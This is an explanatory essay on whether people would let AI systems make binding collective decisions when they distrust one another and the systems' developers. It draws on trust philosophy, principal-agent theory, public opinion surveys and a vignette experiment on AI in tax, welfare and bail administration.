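# Whether people would let AI systems make collective decisions when they distrust each other and the systems' developers

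## What it means to delegate a decision, and what kinds of trust that takes

Delegating a decision means giving another party the authority to make it, rather than asking that party for advice. Groups routinely delegate collective decisions, which bind every member including those who disagree, to councils, judges and officials. AI systems, software that learns from data to produce forecasts, texts and choices, can now do some of the work behind such decisions, which raises the question of whether a group might delegate the decisions themselves to an AI system. One argument for doing so is that people who would not let each other decide might accept a decider that belongs to none of them. The main objection is that some organisation built the system, and people may distrust that organisation too.

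Suppose a town has to divide next year's budget. Residents of the old centre want a new school roof, residents on the hill want their road repaired before winter, and each group believes the other would take whatever it could if it had the votes. A councillor proposes that an AI system divide the money. Before anyone can sensibly vote on this, the councillor has to explain how much authority the system would have.

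| Arrangement | What the system does | What the council still does |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | Estimates what the roof and the road would cost and how many residents use each | Draws up the budget and votes on it |
| The system recommends | Proposes a complete division of the money | Adopts, amends or ignores the proposal |
| The system decides, subject to human approval | Sets a division that takes effect once the council approves it | Approves or refuses, without drafting a budget of its own |
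| The system holds final authority | Sets a division that takes effect at once | Nothing, before the money moves |

If a system only informs or recommends, the council still makes the decision, so the town has delegated nothing, however closely it follows the advice. Delegation begins when the system sets the budget and the council can only accept or refuse it. Delegation is complete when the system has final authority, meaning it can settle a decision without human approval.

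*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) makes a similar distinction in its framework for moving decisions from a single authority, such as an AI company, to democratic processes. At the lowest level, the public only provides input, which the authority interprets as it wishes. From the third level up, the public's decisions are binding. The framework also allows different levels for different matters. A town could likewise let a system decide the order of road repairs but ask it only for estimates when considering whether to close a school.

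Human approval is the hardest arrangement to define, because a right to refuse can give people a lot of control or almost none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts systems into five levels by the role that remains for the human user. At the fourth level the user is an "approver", whom the system consults when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs approval for an action. At the fifth the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper lists keeping approvals meaningful as an open problem. A council that receives a 300-page budget on the evening before the deadline, with no alternative draft, is allowed to refuse it but probably won't. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, distinguishes a system's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice.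 The town could keep the authority on paper while the system worked with almost complete autonomy.

Being able to correct a decision afterwards is different from approving it beforehand. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, classes automated lending decisions as less than fully autonomous if humans can override them later. Residents affected by a council's budget may care most about contestability, which is whether they can challenge a decision and have it changed. The council's approval of a budget proposed by an AI system does not give them a right of appeal, but they can have one even if the system has final authority.

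### Trust and reliance

Whichever arrangement the town picks, its residents will depend on something they do not fully control. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished relying on someone or something to behave predictably from trusting a person, which means relying on their goodwill. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were counting on his routine and not on any concern for them.

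People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Customers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food in the local shop may keep buying there because they have no choice, and may count on a new security guard to frighten the poisoner off. They are then relying on the poisoner's fear, even though the poisoner may still wish them harm. Trust, in Baier's first approximation, is instead "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

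Baier then treated trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has been untrustworthy, even if she meant it kindly, because the parents left her in charge of the child, not the decor. Similarly, residents who entrust a system with dividing a fixed budget have not entrusted it with closing the library to enlarge that budget, even if closing it would be a good idea.

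The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trust by interests rather than goodwill. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he wrote that a person trusts someone who has his own reasons to take her interests seriously. The trusted person values their relationship and wants it to continue, so he counts her interests among his own. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest".

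The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the company that supplies the town's system. Suppose the company treats both camps fairly because it wants the town to renew its contract. On Hardin's account, the residents arguably have a good reason to trust it. On Baier's, they are relying on its wish for income, much as a customer relies on a shopkeeper's concern for profit, and trust would also require some goodwill. Either way, this motive lasts only as long as the company values the contract more than what it could gain by treating one camp unfairly.

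Researchers outside philosophy often use a definition of trust that refers to monitoring. *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* (Krueger, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the belief that it will do something important even without monitoring. A town therefore needs less trust if it can monitor what it has delegated. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust an AI system in Baier's sense, since software may have no goodwill, but the people who build and operate it can have goodwill or lack it.

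### How surveys measure trust

The two camps lack interpersonal trust, the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Researchers have measured it for decades with a single question. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of values and beliefs, ask whether "most people can be trusted" or whether "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". A country's score is the share of respondents who choose the trusting answer. According to Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly*, the score exceeds 60% in the Nordic countries, is around 26% in France and Italy, and is about 5% in Colombia and Peru. *Believe A Dane, Not An Albanian*, a reposted ranking of 90 economies based on second-hand figures from the same family of surveys, ranks Denmark first at 74% and Albania last at 3%.

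Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports whether people in 25 countries think most people can or can't be trusted. The share who said most people can be trusted was highest in Sweden, at 83%, and lowest in Turkey, at 14%. The median was 59% across the 16 high-income countries and 27% across the nine middle-income ones.

The two series should not be combined. In Indonesia, 53% of adults gave Pew the trusting answer in 2025, compared with 5% in the 90-economy ranking. In the United States, the figures are 55% and 37%. Survey years and methods also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But a person can easily think both that most people are honest and that one should be careful with them, and World Values Survey respondents have to choose one answer.

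The question is about people in general, who in practice are mostly strangers. *UK public among most trusting in world* reports that 98% of people in the United Kingdom trust those they know personally, while 46% said in 2022 that most people can be trusted. The question also omits the third part of Baier's three-place relation, which is what people would trust others with. Someone may expect a stranger to return a lost wallet and still refuse to let the other half of town write the budget. Survey answers do follow some political divisions, though. In Germany, Pew found that people with an unfavourable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany were 33 percentage points more likely than its supporters to say that most people can be trusted.

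Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as governments, courts and companies, and surveys measure it separately for each. For *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people in 33 member countries how much they trust their national government on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, 40% answered 6 or higher, which the OECD counts as high or moderately high trust, and 43% answered 4 or lower. People trusted the police, the courts and the armed forces most, and they trusted local government and the civil service more than national government. So someone who distrusts government ministers may still accept a judge's ruling or a local official's calculations.

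The OECD defines trust as a belief that another person or institution will act consistently with one's expectation of positive behaviour. This definition is looser than Baier's, and Kant's neighbours would arguably count as trusting him under it. High trust scores for the courts may therefore mean that people believe judges care about them, or only that they find judges predictable.

Interpersonal and institutional trust are related, but they can change differently over time. The OECD notes that trust in other people can predispose a person to trust institutions. Justino and Samarin (2024), in *Social Cohesion and the Social Contract in Uncertain Times*, found that institutional trust had declined sharply worldwide, while trends in interpersonal trust were mixed. The OECD's shorter series shows that trust in national government held steady in its member countries between 2023 and 2025.

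### The principal-agent problem

If the town delegates the decision, economists would call the town the principal and whoever acts on its behalf the agent. (This use of "agent" is much older than "AI agents" and covers lawyers, managers and estate agents.) The principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principal about the task or about its own conduct, and may also want something different. Either condition alone does little damage. A well-informed agent with the same aims would do the job well, and an agent with different aims would have little room to pursue them if the principal could see and judge everything it did.

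Principals respond by monitoring the agent, tying its rewards to the result they want, or narrowing its discretion. Each of these measures has a cost, and some loss usually remains. Economists call the sum of these costs and the remaining loss "agency costs". *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff, 2004) applied the idea to private trusts, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit.

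In the town's case, the agent includes both the software and its developer, the organisation that builds and trains the system and can alter it. The developer can know which data it used, which instructions it gave the system and what it changed in the last update, but the council sees only the result. If the centre receives 60% of the money and the hill 40%, the council cannot tell from those numbers whether the system weighed both sets of needs evenly or gave extra weight to something that suits the developer. The council also cannot compare the result with the right answer, because the camps wanted a machine precisely because they could not agree on one.

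The deployer, the body that puts the system to use, may also have its own interests. In the town, the deployer would be the finance office. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses a system for predicting illness to raise a customer's premium. They argue that even though independent agencies have certified the system, the customer may have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer earns more when the system overestimates the risk, and that this reason holds even if the insurer never overcharges anyone. If one camp controlled the finance office, the other camp would be in a similar position.

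### The argument in five premises

The councillor's case for the AI system has three steps.

1. Many people do not trust one another to decide for everyone.
2. A machine seems to have no side.
3. So people who distrust one another would accept a machine's decisions.

Premise 1 concerns authority over other people, which is narrower than what the standard survey question measures. Premise 2 concerns how impartial the system appears. Residents may be persuaded by the fact that the software owns no house on the hill and has no relatives on the council, whether or not it treats them evenly. Premise 3 is a prediction, and how bold it is depends on how much power the system would have. People who would let a system propose a budget for the council to approve might not give it final authority, and survey researchers have asked about both kinds of power.

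An opponent on the council replies with two further premises.

4. Someone builds the machine and can alter it.
5. Accepting its decisions therefore requires trusting that party, or being able to check what it has done.

Premise 4 is compatible with premise 2, since a machine can look neutral while its developer has interests. Krueger and colleagues make a related point, that an AI system's benevolence and integrity come from its design, programming and regulation and are not intrinsic to it. They add that it is unclear whether people who judge an AI system's trustworthiness have in mind the system, the company that developed it, or both.

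The word "requires" in premise 5 could express a prediction that people will refuse the machine's decisions unless they trust the developer or can check its work. It could also express a standard, under which people who accept the decisions without trust or checks are taking a risk they have no good reason to take. Residents might accept the budget without ever thinking about the developer, which would be evidence against the prediction but not against the standard. Surveys and experiments can test the prediction, but we can apply the standard only if we know what a developer can do to a system and how much of it an outsider could detect.

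## How much authority people say they would give AI systems

The share of people who say they would let an AI system decide for a group ranges from under 4% to over 40% across surveys. Much of that gap comes from the questions, which differ in how much authority the system would have and who would decide in its place. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that gathers public views on AI, asked about several arrangements in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, online surveys in which participants also vote on one another's written answers. The round had 1,103 participants from 69 countries.

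When asked how their community should handle its decisions, half of the respondents (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Few wanted to delegate the decision to either an AI (3.7%) or a human (8.4%). Of those who did, about three in ten chose the AI. The organisation's write-up does not list the answers that the other 38% chose.

In the same write-up, 36.6% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. That is ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide, but the two answers are compatible. A resident may believe that an AI would divide the town's budget better than the council does and still prefer to vote on the budget herself. The first question let people keep the decision, while the second compared only AI and representatives. Where a council already writes the budget, the second comparison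 is closer to the real choice. But someone can think an AI more able than a councillor without wanting to give it any power, so the share who would actually replace their representatives with an AI could lie anywhere between the two figures.

People may refuse AI authority because they doubt that the technology works well enough, so the researchers asked about cases in which AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One of the most widely endorsed explanations was that humans should make the decisions because the decisions affect humans and not the AI. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it.

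This explanation conflicts with the reasoning of the councillor who wants an AI system to divide the town's budget. The councillor recommends the system because it owns no house on the hill and has nothing to gain, but these respondents count its lack of a stake against it. Taken strictly, their argument would also exclude judges, who are supposed to have no stake in the cases they hear. The respondents may have in mind that a judge, unlike an AI system, is subject to the same criminal law as the defendant and could one day be tried under it. If so, a more accurate or more impartial system would not change their answer.

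Respondents were much more willing to accept help, and they often preferred it from AI. On spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28.0% from a human. On rules for online content, the figures were 40.9% and 22.2%. Respondents were less willing to let AI's output bind people or to let AI stand in for them. While 38.0% said that AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5% would base new policy or rules on what it found. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, but fewer than 10% would send one to a meeting in their place.

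A third of respondents (33.0%) would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. Such a system makes decisions within limits that people have already set, much as Baier's babysitter is in charge of the child but not the decor. The town might likewise find it easier to let a system rank road repairs by criteria the council has voted on than to let it choose the criteria. However, some respondents may have chosen the AI because they wanted to avoid a long meeting.

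These percentages come from a sample that does not represent the world's population. The organisation recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. They were disproportionately urban and active online, and 67% were under 35. Each country contributed only 16 people on average, and the organisation says that the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll. If young people who spend a lot of time online like AI more than others do, the general public would be even less willing to let an AI decide.

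### The 58% figure

A much-quoted figure from earlier Global Dialogues, 58%, suggests far more enthusiasm, but sources differ on what it measures. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and that 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's 2025 newsletter *Who do you trust more* repeats both figures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* instead reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of 2025, reports that 58% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives.

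The first version fits the survey best. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants rated how far they trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests, without comparing chatbots to anything else. Other counts of the same question are below 58%. Agnew, the organisation's research director, gives 56.6%, and the organisation's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% for three rounds combined.

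The third version probably mistakenly attaches the 58% figure for trust in chatbots to the question about decisions. Agnew reports that 37% agreed AI could make better decisions than government representatives, the pooled count for three rounds is 38%, and round 9 produced almost the same result. A question that differed only in the word "local" is unlikely to have drawn 58% agreement.

The two totals are not enough to support the second version. If the same people rated both chatbots and officials, the share who trusted their chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both. People who trusted both, or neither, may also have trusted one more than the other. Only a count of individual answers could show how many people trusted chatbots more than their representatives.

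Even the correct figure is weak evidence about collective decisions. A chatbot serves one user at a time, and its whole job is to act in that user's interests. An official has to weigh one resident's interests against everyone else's, and may do the job well by refusing a planning application to protect the neighbours, even though the refusal goes against the applicant's interests. Someone could trust a chatbot with her own questions and still not want it to rule on the planning application, particularly as participants trusted the companies that make chatbots much less than the chatbots themselves.

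### Polls about final authority

When asked about specific decisions with serious consequences for someone, most Americans say they would not give AI final authority. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about hiring, lending, university admissions, parole and who should get a medical procedure first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision, and 45% to 54% did not want AI to play any part. More people would let AI assist, but only 34% supported this for hiring and 26% for parole.

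Half of the Global Dialogues participants wanted AI to help with community decisions, while about half of Americans would keep it out of the decisions in the Rutgers question altogether. The samples differ, and so do the questions. In the Global Dialogues question, AI helps the respondent decide, whereas in the Rutgers question it helps an employer, a bank or a parole board decide about someone who may be in the respondent's position. Americans were reluctant even though 46% of the same adults expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. The Rutgers team used an online panel without random selection and weighted the answers to match the US population, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large gap between support for AI assisting and support for AI deciding.

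A poll of younger Americans found a very different level of support. For *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025. According to the company, the proposal was to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Of all respondents, 41% supported the proposal (21% strongly), 49% opposed it (35% strongly), and 10% were not sure.

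Age probably explains part of the difference from the Rutgers result, but the questions differ too. The Rutgers respondents could choose to have AI assist while a human decides, but the young voters could only support the proposal, oppose it or say that they were not sure. No answer suited a voter who wants AI to do more in government but not to rule. The young voters were also comparing AI with lawmakers, whom many people dislike as a group. And the proposal did not mention a specific decision that an AI might get wrong, whereas questions about parole or medical priority bring a particular person to mind.

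In the same poll, 36% supported giving an AI system authority to determine individual rights, including those of speech, religion and property, and 35% supported giving it control of the world's largest militaries, with the stated purpose of reducing the number of people who die in war. On AI control of the militaries, 40% were strongly opposed and 15% strongly in favour. Support varied by only six percentage points across all the powers in the poll, although the powers are very different. Many respondents may have been expressing a general attitude to AI, or agreeing with whatever the question proposed, as people commonly do, rather than judging each power separately.

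The Heartland Institute, a US free-market think tank, sponsored the poll and conducted it jointly with Rasmussen Reports. Donald Kendal, director of Heartland's Emerging Issues Center, described the results as an "AI strong man mentality" and blamed disillusionment with existing institutions. A sponsor that wants to raise an alarm has a reason to choose dramatic questions, though this does not make the answers false. The published results do not show whether Kendal's explanation is right, because they break support down by sex, age and race, with 46% of men and 37% of women backing AI control of policy, but not by trust in institutions.

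In January 2019, before chatbots became common, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in the United Kingdom, Spain, Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands, and a quarter of them preferred AI to politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* describes them in one sentence as preferring that AI make policy decisions, and in another as preferring that it "guide" them. AI could guide decisions without having any authority, so the quarter may include people who only wanted ministers to get better advice. The same respondents also expected governments to regulate new technology and limit automation, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to get rid of politicians. The Rasmussen poll covered different countries and ages and used different wording, so the rise from 25% to 41% is not evidence of a trend.

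People may draw a similar line when politicians are the ones using AI. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a survey by the TrustTracker research team in the United Kingdom and Japan, in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to machines. This line is hard to enforce in practice. A member who asks a chatbot to summarise a bill is using a tool, but if she regularly votes as the summaries suggest, the chatbot has considerable influence over the law, though it has no formal authority.

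People's answers about their personal lives also depend on what the AI system may do. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before about tasks such as booking travel and managing money. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting an AI carry out much of a task while a person kept some involvement, oversight or final authority.

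Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, argue that accepting a technology is different from ceding authority to it. They analysed answers that 30,994 people in 35 countries gave in 2023, and found people most willing to have an AI companion, then an AI mental-health adviser, then an AI teacher for their children, and least willing to have an AI doctor. The wording may have contributed to this ranking, because respondents were asked whether they would "use" a companion for support with daily tasks but whether they would "let" an AI diagnose them. Diagnosis is also a different job and gives the AI more authority. Willingness differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for personal traits such as optimism, anxiety and trust in online information. Averages across 69 countries, like those in the Global Dialogues, can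 hide differences of that size.

### An experiment with tax, welfare and bail

Poll respondents have to imagine how an AI system would govern, so two people who give the same answer may have imagined different things. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, reduced this problem by giving people short descriptions of imagined situations (vignettes) and varying the details at random. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, balanced the sample by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed responses from the 1,198 who passed at least one of the two attention checks.

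Each participant read three vignettes, one each on tax returns, welfare benefits and bail. The version of each vignette was chosen at random from five. The tax versions were as follows.

- **Human officials.** Staff check each return by hand. They are slow and sometimes make mistakes, and refunds can take a long time.
- **AI with benefits.** An AI system checks each return in seconds and spots typing errors. Refunds arrive sooner and costs fall.
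- **Benefits, but hard to reverse.** The tax office has also laid off many of its auditors. When the system makes systematic errors, nobody has the expertise to find the cause, and a return to human checking is hardly possible.
- **Benefits, but hard to challenge.** Officials still have to sign every assessment, but they have too many to read and approve most of them without review. The AI also handles the first objection, and a taxpayer has to go to court to get a human review.
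- **Benefits, but hard to understand.** The manufacturer refuses to disclose the system's data and rules. Critics suspect that it favours wealthy taxpayers, and nobody can check.

The researchers call the last three concerns dependency, contestability and assessability. They derived these from the principal-agent problem, treating the government and ultimately the public as the principal and the AI as the agent. A principal who cannot dismiss an agent, overturn its decisions or understand what it does has little control over it, even if the agent has no aims of its own.

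After each vignette, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7. Two measured trust in government (that it always acts in citizens' best interests, and that it makes quick and good decisions). The other two measured a sense of lost control (that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and that anonymous forces make the decisions that affect the respondent's life). The table gives the averages across the three policy areas. Some averages are derived from the paper's statistical estimates.

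| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits, but hard to reverse | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but hard to understand | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The benefits raised trust by half a point, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. They also raised people's sense of having lost control by 0.36 points, an effect the researchers had made no prediction about. So people can think better of a government for using AI and still feel that they have less say in what it does. The increase in trust may partly reflect how the researchers measured it, since one of the two trust statements is about quick and good decisions and the vignette had just described a faster and more accurate office.

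When people also read about one of the three concerns, they trusted the AI system less than human officials, and their sense of lost control rose by more than a full point. The benefits, which were still in the text, did not make up for the drawbacks. The version that was hard to challenge is particularly relevant to the town council, because a human still officially approved every tax assessment. Most definitions would count this as human approval, but participants reacted almost as strongly as they did when nobody could understand the system or do without it.

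Participants also said whether the state in the vignette should use more AI, less AI or the same amount. After reading about one of the three concerns, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less. After reading only about the benefits, 23% wanted more AI than the vignette described. The result for human officials is less certain. The working paper gives 45.4% as the share who then wanted more AI, but it gives the same figure for the share who felt a lack of control, and one of these may be an error. The odds in the paper's appendix imply that, after reading about human officials, about 55% of people wanted more AI in welfare and 45% in tax, but only 32% in bail, where a mistake can put someone in jail.

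Wuttke and colleagues describe their results as robust in all three policy areas. Their estimates for each area support this more strongly for the three concerns' effect on lost control than for their effect on trust. In welfare, trust fell by only 0.24 points when the system was hard to reverse and by 0.20 when it was hard to challenge, and either fall could be due to chance. The benefits also raised trust most in welfare, by 0.67 points. The welfare vignette with human officials described waits of four to six weeks and hardship for people in urgent need. Participants may have been more forgiving of an AI system there because the office it replaced was doing so badly, although the researchers did not test this.

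A pre-test with 301 other people checked whether readers understood the vignettes as intended. People agreed more strongly that the government could no longer function effectively without AI when they read that the system was hard to reverse (a rise of 1.57 points). The version that described only benefits also raised agreement, by 0.81 points, even though it mentioned no layoffs or loss of expertise. Some people evidently inferred that the government would come to depend on a system described as fast and useful.

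### What a vignette can show

People were randomly assigned a version of the text, so the groups who read each version should be similar. The differences in the table are therefore effects of the text, which an ordinary poll could not establish. For instance, if people who distrust AI also tend to feel powerless, a poll would show the correlation but not whether either causes the other. It is harder to determine which part of the text produced the effect.

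Each of the three added paragraphs contains bad news beyond the concern it represents. The tax office that cannot return to human checking has also just made systematic errors. The office whose decisions are hard to challenge has also become a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and the system that nobody understands may also be favouring the rich. A reader could object to these details and hardly think about whether the change can be reversed, the decisions challenged or the system understood. The three versions had nearly identical effects, as one would expect if readers were responding to bad news in general. The pre-test counts against the simplest form of this explanation, because each paragraph shifted the specific belief it targeted. However, it does not show that those beliefs, rather than the other bad news, caused the loss of trust.

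Some of the effect on control may also come from respondents more or less repeating the text. Someone who has just read that an authority is "at the mercy of the AI system" and then agrees that "we are losing control" may be describing the imagined country accurately. Her answer is still informative, since she could have decided that a fast refund mattered more. But it depends on her accepting the story, which a real government would dispute. Ministers would point to the appeals they had handled, opponents would point to the appeals ministers had refused, and most people would hear some of both.

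The 65.6% to 70.5% of participants who wanted less AI had read about a state in which AI already did most of the work with little effective supervision. Some of them might accept a system that proposes decisions for officials to check, so these figures do not measure how much of the public opposes AI in government. They are also compatible with the large minorities who wanted more AI after reading about slow human officials.

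The experiment also did not test an AI system with a lot of authority, published rules, a quick appeal to a human and enough trained staff to take over if it fails, which is the arrangement a cautious town would be most likely to propose. Comparing this arrangement with the four AI versions it did test would show whether safeguards restore the trust people lose when safeguards are missing, or whether people feel a loss of control whenever a machine decides. The benefits version hints at the second, since the sense of lost control rose there even though no missing safeguard was mentioned. But that version didn't mention any working safeguards either, and readers may have assumed there were none.

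A vignette cannot record how people behave when an AI system actually handles their taxes. A survey participant spends a few minutes answering, loses nothing by objecting and never receives the refund. Tax offices usually don't ask a taxpayer beforehand whether an AI should check her return. She may get used to it because her refund comes quickly, or turn against it after one bad assessment. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that attitudes to delegation will change and warns that handing decisions to AI could become the default. That could happen even if people kept telling researchers that they opposed it. A resident who believes that an AI should never decide her taxes may still pay an automated bill because an appeal would cost more than the bill, and the tax office could not tell from her payment whether she had accepted the system or just given up on challenging it.

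## Whether distrust of other people makes a machine more acceptable

Governments began to replace officials' judgement with fixed calculations long before they had AI systems. In his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. For example, if powerful opponents suspect an engineer of favouring his friends, he has to justify a dam with a method that would give the same answer whoever applied it, whereas his word would be enough if everyone accepted his judgement.

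One of Porter's cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and levees. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood-control projects, whoever received them, to exceed their costs. Railways and electricity companies disputed the Corps' figures because its projects competed with their business, and rival federal agencies wanted to build some of the same dams. Under this pressure, the Corps turned its rough estimates into increasingly uniform rules for putting a money value on things like avoided flood damage. British actuaries, another of Porter's cases, felt less need for such rules. In the 1850s they had enough social standing to tell Parliament that no formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgement about whether a life insurance company was sound.

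The councillor's proposal for the town budget responds to the same kind of distrust. But the Corps' opponents could redo its arithmetic and object to a particular figure, while residents may find no calculation they can follow in an AI system that has learned from data. Porter's history is therefore better evidence that distrust makes people want impersonal rules than that it makes them want machines.

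The substitution hypothesis holds that people who distrust other people turn to AI as a replacement. The rival spillover hypothesis holds that distrust of people and institutions extends to the AI systems they build and use. A resident could fit both hypotheses if she wants AI to divide a budget because she expects an opposing group to cheat, but also suspects that the AI's developers will cheat.

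### Countries with little interpersonal trust

The most direct evidence for substitution comes from comparing countries. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (Informatik-Spektrum, 2026) compared interpersonal trust scores from the World Values Survey with trust in AI from a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Across the 38 countries with both scores, trust in AI tended to be higher where fewer people trusted each other, with a correlation of −0.346. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). The correlation between countries' ranks, which is less sensitive to extreme scores, was slightly stronger, at −0.406.

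About 12% of the variation in one score goes with variation in the other, a share found by squaring the correlation. That share is uncertain because there are so few countries. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.60, a fairly strong relationship, to −0.03, almost none.

The article interprets the result as substitution, with AI compensating for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy. But countries with little interpersonal trust also tend to be poorer, as Pew's figures suggest, and many are less democratic. Either difference could affect opinions of AI.

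*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) used the same Melbourne and KPMG survey to study the political difference. It compared trust in AI in 47 countries with their scores on the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 Democracy Index. Each extra point on the index was associated with 0.18 points less trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Democracy scores alone accounted for 47% of the variation in trust in AI, about four times the share associated with interpersonal trust, although the two papers cover different sets of countries.

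Kiss and Rosa-García then adjusted for each country's income per person, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI. The estimate for trust fell from 0.18 to 0.04 points, and the remainder could be due to chance. Democracy was still associated with lower acceptance of AI and a lower opinion of its trustworthiness. The correlation of −0.346 does not adjust for any other differences, so it could also nearly disappear once they are included. A better test would put interpersonal trust into the same model as income, democracy and knowledge of AI, though 47 countries are too few to separate many causes. The paper is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

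None of the explanations Kiss and Rosa-García propose involves distrust of other people. Citizens of less democratic countries may be used to unexplained decisions, may defer more to authority, or may defend the institutions they live under and extend the same tolerance to AI. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries. Respondents in flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI and more trust in government bodies than those in full democracies. If people turned to AI because their institutions had failed them, a more positive attitude to AI should have come with less trust in government.

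### Two invented countries

Even a perfectly adjusted correlation between countries would not show what individuals do. Consider two invented countries with 100 people each.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust others | 20, of whom 14 trust AI (70%) | 60, of whom 27 trust AI (45%) |
| People who do not trust others | 80, of whom 48 trust AI (60%) | 40, of whom 14 trust AI (35%) |
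| Everyone | 62 trust AI (62%) | 41 trust AI (41%) |

Within both country A and country B, people who trust others are ten percentage points more likely to trust AI than people who don't, which looks like spillover. Between the countries, the pattern looks like substitution, since country A has less interpersonal trust and more trust in AI. This is because people in country A are 25 points more likely to trust AI than people in country B with the same trust in others. The reason might be fast economic growth, or newspapers that rarely report AI failures.

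The totals fit the opposite pattern equally well. Suppose that 50% of trusting people and 65% of distrustful people trusted AI in country A, and 35% and 50% did in country B. The totals would still be 62% and 41%, but distrustful people in each country would be more likely to trust AI. Inferring how individuals behave from the averages of their groups is known as the ecological fallacy. The councillor is trying to persuade people who live in the same town, so she needs to know whether the more distrustful residents are the ones who would accept the machine.

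### Trusting and distrustful individuals

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey of 8,551 US adults, who answered almost the same trust question that was used for the country scores. They also rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and Jones converted the ratings to a scale from −3 to 3. Those who said that most people can be trusted averaged 1.11, and those who said you can't be too careful averaged 0.89. The gap is small, but with so many respondents it is unlikely to be chance. The more trusting respondents were more supportive of AI, which is the opposite of the pattern between countries.

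Jones speculated that less trusting people would more easily imagine nefarious uses of AI, which is a form of spillover. Trusting people may also support AI more because they are less cautious. Each extra point of willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.20 points more support, nearly as much as the gap between trusting and careful people. Supporting the development of AI is also very different from accepting its decisions.

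Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States to rate the trustworthiness of various people, AI with a physical body (such as robots) and AI that is only software (such as chatbots). In both countries, people who gave higher ratings to family, friends or strangers also tended to give higher ratings to AI. The weakest of these correlations were 0.15 in China and 0.17 in the United States. Some people give high marks to everything they rate, which would produce a positive correlation even if their trust in people had no influence on their trust in AI.

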